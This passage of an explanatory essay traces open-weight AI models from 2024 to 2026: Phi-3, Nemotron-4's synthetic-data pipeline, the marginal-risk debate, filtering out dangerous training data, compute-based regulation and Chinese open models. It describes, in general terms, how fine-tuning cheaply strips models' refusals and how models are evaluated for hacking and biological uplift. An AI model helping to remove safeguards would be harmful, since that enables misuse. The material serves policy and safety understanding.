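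At 4 bits per weight, Phi-3-mini takes up about 1.8 gigabytes. Microsoft ran it offline on an iPhone 14, where it generated more than 12 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

Phi-3-mini's main weakness is factual recall. On TriviaQA, it scored 64.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 85.8. Microsoft attributed this to size, saying a small model can't store many facts. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-small, a later version with 7 billion parameters, did even worse at 58.1, while Mistral 7B, which is about the same size, scored 75.2. The choice of training data probably matters as much, since Microsoft had deliberately filtered out facts. Microsoft suggested connecting the model to a search engine, and showed an example where this corrected a wrong answer about the Olympics.

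### Phi-3's safety tests and Microsoft's reasons for releasing it

Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on examples of helpful and harmless answers. An internal red team then looked for failures, and the researchers added training data to address what it found. They also compared the finished model with others, using GPT-4 both to play the user in simulated conversations and to grade the answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 7. Two of the results, from the August 2024 revision of the report, show how often each model's answers scored 3 or higher:

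| Task | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a harmful text | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarising a harmful text | 10.0% | 10.3% | 8.2% |

Phi-3-mini did best on the first task and Llama 3 on the second. The differences are small, and GPT-4 can misjudge an answer, so the table isn't enough to rank the models. The results suggest that a model small enough for a phone could have much the same safety training as models twice its size.

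Microsoft published Phi-3-mini under the permissive MIT licence. It could offer such generous terms because it was OpenAI's partner and largest investor, and sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud service, Azure. Like Google, Microsoft offered both open and closed models, but its strongest closed models came from OpenAI.

Phi-3 did not threaten that business. In Axios' *Microsoft releases open-source small language model* (2024), Sébastien Bubeck, the vice president in charge of the research, advised customers to use a frontier model for anything "very, very high-stakes", such as healthcare, and Phi-3 where speed and cost mattered more. Within Microsoft, a large model already passed simpler requests to a small one.

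Microsoft's *Introducing Phi-3* gives farming as an example of where a small model helps, because farmers may lack a reliable internet connection. The Indian conglomerate ITC was using Phi-3 in an app that reaches more than a million farmers. Customers could download the model for free, but Microsoft also offered it on Azure, with tools for fine-tuning and running it. A cheap model could bring in customers who would later pay for a more expensive one.

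### Nemotron-4 340B and its synthetic data

Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, released Nemotron-4 340B on 14 June 2024. It is a dense model with 340 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as Llama 3 70B. Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, using about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Few people could run it, because Nvidia chose the size so that the model would just fit on one of its own servers with eight H100 chips, at one byte per weight.

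Nvidia published a base model, an instruct model and a reward model, which scores answers written by other models. It intended the set mainly for producing synthetic data, and it had used the same method to make the instruct model. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains the process:

1. **Prompts.** A language model, the generator, lists topics and writes questions and tasks about them. It then makes these more detailed, because its first attempts are usually short. Nvidia collected 3,000 topics this way, plus 12,000 keywords from Python programming and 17,000 from mathematics. It also added real requests that people had sent to chatbots.
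2. **Answers.** The generator answers the prompts. To produce longer conversations, it alternates between playing the assistant and playing a user with a specified personality. Nvidia deleted phrases such as "thank you" from the user's side to make it more realistic.
3. **Scoring.** The reward model rates each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum gives the overall score.
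4. **Filtering.** Nvidia discards conversations that score below a threshold. For another part of the training, it keeps pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Where a maths problem has a known solution, that decides which answer is better.
5. **Training.** A base model learns to imitate the good conversations, and then to prefer the better answer in each pair.
6. **Repetition.** The resulting instruct model becomes the generator for the next round.

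Nvidia first used Mixtral to generate synthetic data, partly because of its permissive licence. Meta banned using the output of Llama 2 or Llama 3 to improve other models, which would have ruled them out. After one round, Nvidia's new model was already better than Mixtral, partly because of the synthetic data and partly because it started from a stronger base model. Nvidia was still training that base model, but the version used in the first round was already stronger than Mixtral's.

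The reward model's accuracy matters because its mistakes end up in the training data. Nvidia built it from the Nemotron base model by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs the five ratings. Rating verbosity separately makes it easier to avoid rewarding an answer just for being long. Nvidia had previously used an ordinary language model to choose between answers. On pairs that were hard to tell apart, that method was right 54% of the time, while the reward model was right 87% of the time.

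Nvidia also used the scores to improve the last part of training. The standard method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model in training with a copy from before this stage. For each pair of answers it calculates

gap = β × [log(*p*₁ / *q*₁) − log(*p*₂ / *q*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the better and the worse answer, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are those from the earlier copy, and β is a constant. Training widens the gap, making the better answer relatively more likely, but ignores how much better it is, so a worse answer that is nearly as good is treated the same way as a terrible one.

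Nvidia's variant, reward-aware preference optimisation, instead trains the model towards a gap equal to the difference between the two reward scores. The target is 0.2 for answers that score 4.0 and 3.8, and 3.0 for answers that score 4.0 and 1.0. Three rounds of this raised the model's score from 61.7% to 79.9% on a test of following instructions exactly.

Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-labelled examples in the whole process, half of them to train the reward model, while Meta had used over 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3. More than 98% of the data for turning Nvidia's base model into the instruct model was synthetic. Nvidia relied on people more than these figures suggest, because it also used real users' prompts and existing collections of problems with solutions, and Mixtral had itself learned from human-written text. But Nvidia needed much less of the expensive work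 of having people write and compare answers.

The finished model performed well, but not as well as its size would suggest. Nvidia's annotators compared it with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts, and it won 28% of the time, tied 47% and lost 25%. It beat Llama 3 70B on most of the tests Nvidia reported but was worse at programming, scoring 73.2% on HumanEval to Llama 3's 81.7%.

### Why a chip maker gave it away

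Nvidia's Ankit Patel writes in *NVIDIA Releases Open Synthetic Data Generation Pipeline for Training Large Language Models* that good training data can be "prohibitively expensive". A business that can't afford the data won't train a model, so it won't need chips for training. Free synthetic data removes that obstacle, and producing it also takes a lot of computation. Nvidia's model card, *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct*, lists only Nvidia chips as suitable hardware, and the model needs sixteen H100s at full precision.

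Nvidia also designed the models to work with its own software for training and running language models. The software is free, but businesses can pay for a version with support. The trade publication DIGITIMES later argued that Nvidia's open models in general could deepen the company's hold on the market for AI computing.

The licence allows commercial use and modified versions, and Nvidia claims no ownership of the models' output (Nvidia, 2024). Users can therefore train their own models on that output, including models they sell. Seven months earlier, the licence for Nvidia's previous models had prohibited using their output to improve any other company's language model (Nvidia, 2023), a rule that would have made Nemotron useless for its main purpose.

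Nvidia rated Nemotron's content safety as comparable to that of Llama 3 70B, but also reported that the model was weak at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training. In the announcement, Patel said only that the model had performed well "across a wide range of risk indicators", and advised users to check that the synthetic data was safe and accurate. That advice matters more for Nemotron than for an ordinary chatbot, because a harmful or false answer that gets through the filter can become part of another model's training data.

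## The safety debate and the companies' later choices, 2024 to 2026

### Google's argument and how to test it

Google defended the release of Gemma on the grounds that larger systems were already available. *Gemma* argues that the release would therefore have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The argument that Gemma added little risk beyond that of existing models is hard to dispute, because by February 2024 anyone could download Llama 2 70B or Mixtral, and both scored higher on MMLU. The comparison with larger closed models is weaker, because OpenAI can cut off a customer who seems to be writing malware with GPT-4, while Google can't cut off someone running a downloaded copy of Gemma. Google said it emphasized safety because of the "irreversible nature" of the release, and that it might stagger the release of more capable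 models.

Google also noted that nobody had an established way to evaluate the harms of open models. Kapoor and colleagues proposed one six days after Gemma came out. To find the marginal risk for a particular kind of misuse, they recommend six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
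4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people were already fine-tuning open image models to depict specific individuals. They also found the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse. Google's brief assessment of Gemma would not have done much better by the same standard, as it doesn't go through the threats one by one.

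### Small risks that add up

If every developer compares its model's risk with that of the last model released, small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. If each release raises the chance of some harm by 5% over the previous level, every developer can fairly call its own contribution small, but after 20 releases the chance is 2.65 times its original level. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning.

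Estimates of a model's marginal risk depend on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already out. Google compared Gemma with existing AI systems, so its baseline rises with every release. Meta's uplift test for Llama 3 used web search as the baseline, which is much closer to fixed.

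Companies can also use each other's releases as an excuse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some safety frameworks let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, compares this to a laboratory that might leak a dangerous virus and defends itself by pointing to another with equally bad security.

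The analogy with a leaky laboratory works for only some risks. A second leaky laboratory adds its own chance of a leak, but a second model with the same abilities may add almost nothing for a criminal who already has the first. Google's argument relied on this redundancy. But GovAI points out that accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, probably increase with the number of users, so another model can add to them even if it has no new abilities.

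The baseline can move quickly in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which British and American government institutes tested together. K3 was a moderate step up from other open models. It scored 32% on a benchmark of attacks on software, against 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

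By September, the 2024 judgement that open models add little to hacking was badly out of date. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

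Defenders of marginal risk have two good replies. Kapoor and colleagues never treated their assessment as permanent, and their judgement on software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also observes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. It recommends setting a tolerable level of risk in advance, so that developers can keep making the marginal comparison but also measure total risk against a baseline that doesn't drift.

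### Models that improve after release

The other main objection is that a release-day test measures the model only as it is then. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that fine-tuning and other fairly simple measures can greatly improve a model without expensive retraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a baseline comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm may follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past its safeguards.

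One answer is that the same methods improve everyone else's models too. Someone can make Gemma 7B better at writing malware, but they would do better to start from a newer and larger model. This argument works well for a small model that is already behind, but not for one close to the best available, because there is no better model to start from instead.

Developers can at least test for the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends evaluating open models after malicious fine-tuning, in which testers deliberately train the model to be harmful. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 and concluded that even the altered version did not reach its internal threshold for high risk.

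The scores were less comforting than that conclusion. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model in a test of practical knowledge for biological work. Other open models scored about the same, so the marginal risk looked small. But the best models were also within five points of the score OpenAI estimated for human experts. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such assessments follow a "moving target" and have no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations.

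### What safety researchers gain

Open weights also help safety researchers, who can use them to examine the calculations behind a model's answers. In July 2024 Google published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features", chosen from a very large set. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. Gemma Scope contains over 30 million features, which outside researchers can switch on or off to see how Gemma's behaviour changes.

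Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model's safety measures can prevent some research. They cite a study that simulated online behavior, including insults, which most closed models would have refused to produce.

These benefits are real, and they partly depend on releasing base models as well as instruct models, but they don't justify releasing everything. Most of this research needs a reasonably good model whose internals researchers can inspect, and Gemma 2 already was one. The benefits therefore support Google's dual strategy better than they support publishing a company's most capable model.

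### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Since users can delete external filters and fine-tune away refusals, researchers have looked for protections inside the model that are harder to remove. If a model never learned dangerous information, for example, an attacker would have to teach it that information.

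In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Filtering didn't harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects much less when a model can search the web.

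Moonshot tried something similar to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this ability had grown during training, though Moonshot had not aimed for it. The company traced the growth to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

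Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
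|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed only a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

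The difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably has two causes. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training the existing K3 further, so it started with whatever K3 had learned. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than knowledge of pathogens is. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents.

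Moonshot justified the release much as Google had justified Gemma. It did not want open weights to make AI more capable of cyberattacks than it already was, and said that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. A three-month delay gives defenders some time to use the closed models to find and fix software flaws first, but it isn't long for a hospital or water company that takes years to replace its software.

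### Compute thresholds and the law

Marginal risk is difficult to write into law, so governments used training compute as a rough substitute. The following estimates use six operations per active parameter per token, and the last row is the larger version of Llama 3 that Meta released in July 2024:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of the 2023 US order's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
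| Gemma 7B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.3% |
| Arctic | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4% | 0.4% |
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6.3% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 184% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Of the models released between February and June 2024, only Nemotron exceeds this threshold. Models below it with a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that excludes companies above a certain number of users doesn't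 count as free and open-source, so the Llama 3 and DBRX licences don't qualify.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the European market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines don't require them to retrain an old model if that isn't possible. Nvidia may therefore have to document and assess Nemotron, but the law can't make the company recall copies that people have downloaded.

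The guidelines also cover people who modify a model. As a rule of thumb, someone counts as the developer of a new model only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Nemotron that would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as much as Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule does not cover the kind of modification that worries safety researchers most.

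US President Biden's executive order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report on their training runs and safety tests, but did not limit what they could publish. None of the 2024 models reached that threshold, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 uses the same threshold and requires large developers of models above it to publish a safety framework.

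In July 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights but left open the possibility of later limits. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, encouraging companies to release open models because of their value to business, research and American influence abroad. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the EU, the US, China and the UK, finds large differences in safety practice between countries and between developers.

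Compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, half as many as Llama 3 70B and a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 a month later, and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

### What the companies did next

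Meta changed course the most. When it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter calling open source "the path forward". Meta also published the kind of test results it had withheld in April. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that volunteers who planned mock biological or chemical attacks did not do significantly better with the model and the internet than with the internet alone.

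A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta had released two Llama 4 models, in April 2025, but not the largest one it had announced. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions. Safety is one explanation. Another is that Meta was spending enormous sums on computing and researchers, and may have come to see such expensive models as products rather than infrastructure to share with competitors.

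OpenAI, by contrast, moved toward open weights. After DeepSeek's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. In August, it released two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Like Google, OpenAI now offered open-weight models alongside closed ones.

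Google has stayed with that strategy and loosened the license terms. It released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, without the long list of prohibited uses that came with the first Gemma. Microsoft continued the Phi series in December 2024 with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained largely on synthetic data. The company has since begun to build its own larger closed models and depends less on OpenAI.

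Nvidia has become more open. With Nemotron 3, which it began releasing in December 2025, it published much of the training data as well as the weights. Its reasons for releasing models openly are the same as in 2024.

Databricks and Snowflake largely stopped competing to build general models, and by early 2026 neither had published a general-purpose successor to DBRX or Arctic. Both signed large agreements to offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to their customers, and Snowflake's researchers turned to models for narrower tasks, such as writing database queries. The change makes sense for companies whose main business is data, given how quickly Llama 3 had overtaken DBRX.

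### Chinese models and the response in Congress

Chinese companies took over much of Meta's former position in open-weight models. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and in August 2026 the *Singapore Consensus* put the gap at several months. Moonshot's first results showed Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, close to the leading American models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks may overstate a model's reliability in real work.

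Success has made some of these companies less generous. Moonshot charged about $12 per million tokens for K3, close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models. It published the weights under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. The House committees note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta's does.

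The committees' joint report of 20 November 2026 shows how widely American businesses use the models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each, and estimated that replacing one would take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

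The two Republican chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. They accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the output of American models and train on it, and argue that Beijing is using cheap models to make other countries dependent. They also cite break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case shows criminals use open models, but measuring the marginal risk would also require knowing whether the attacker could have succeeded with other tools.

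The worry about dependence is less convincing for models that companies already run themselves. Airbnb runs its copies of Qwen on servers in the US, and Alibaba can't switch them off. The committees accept that this hosting greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A customer that needs the next version is more dependent on the developer, which can charge for it or keep it closed. Hidden flaws are a separate problem, and ordinary tests may not find them.

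Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen make 12 recommendations, which are not law. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, require better records of which models a product contains, and fund an American open-weight programme. The last proposal would give businesses a domestic choice, but it wouldn't solve the cybersecurity problem the chairmen describe, because criminals could download a powerful American model and remove its safeguards just as easily.
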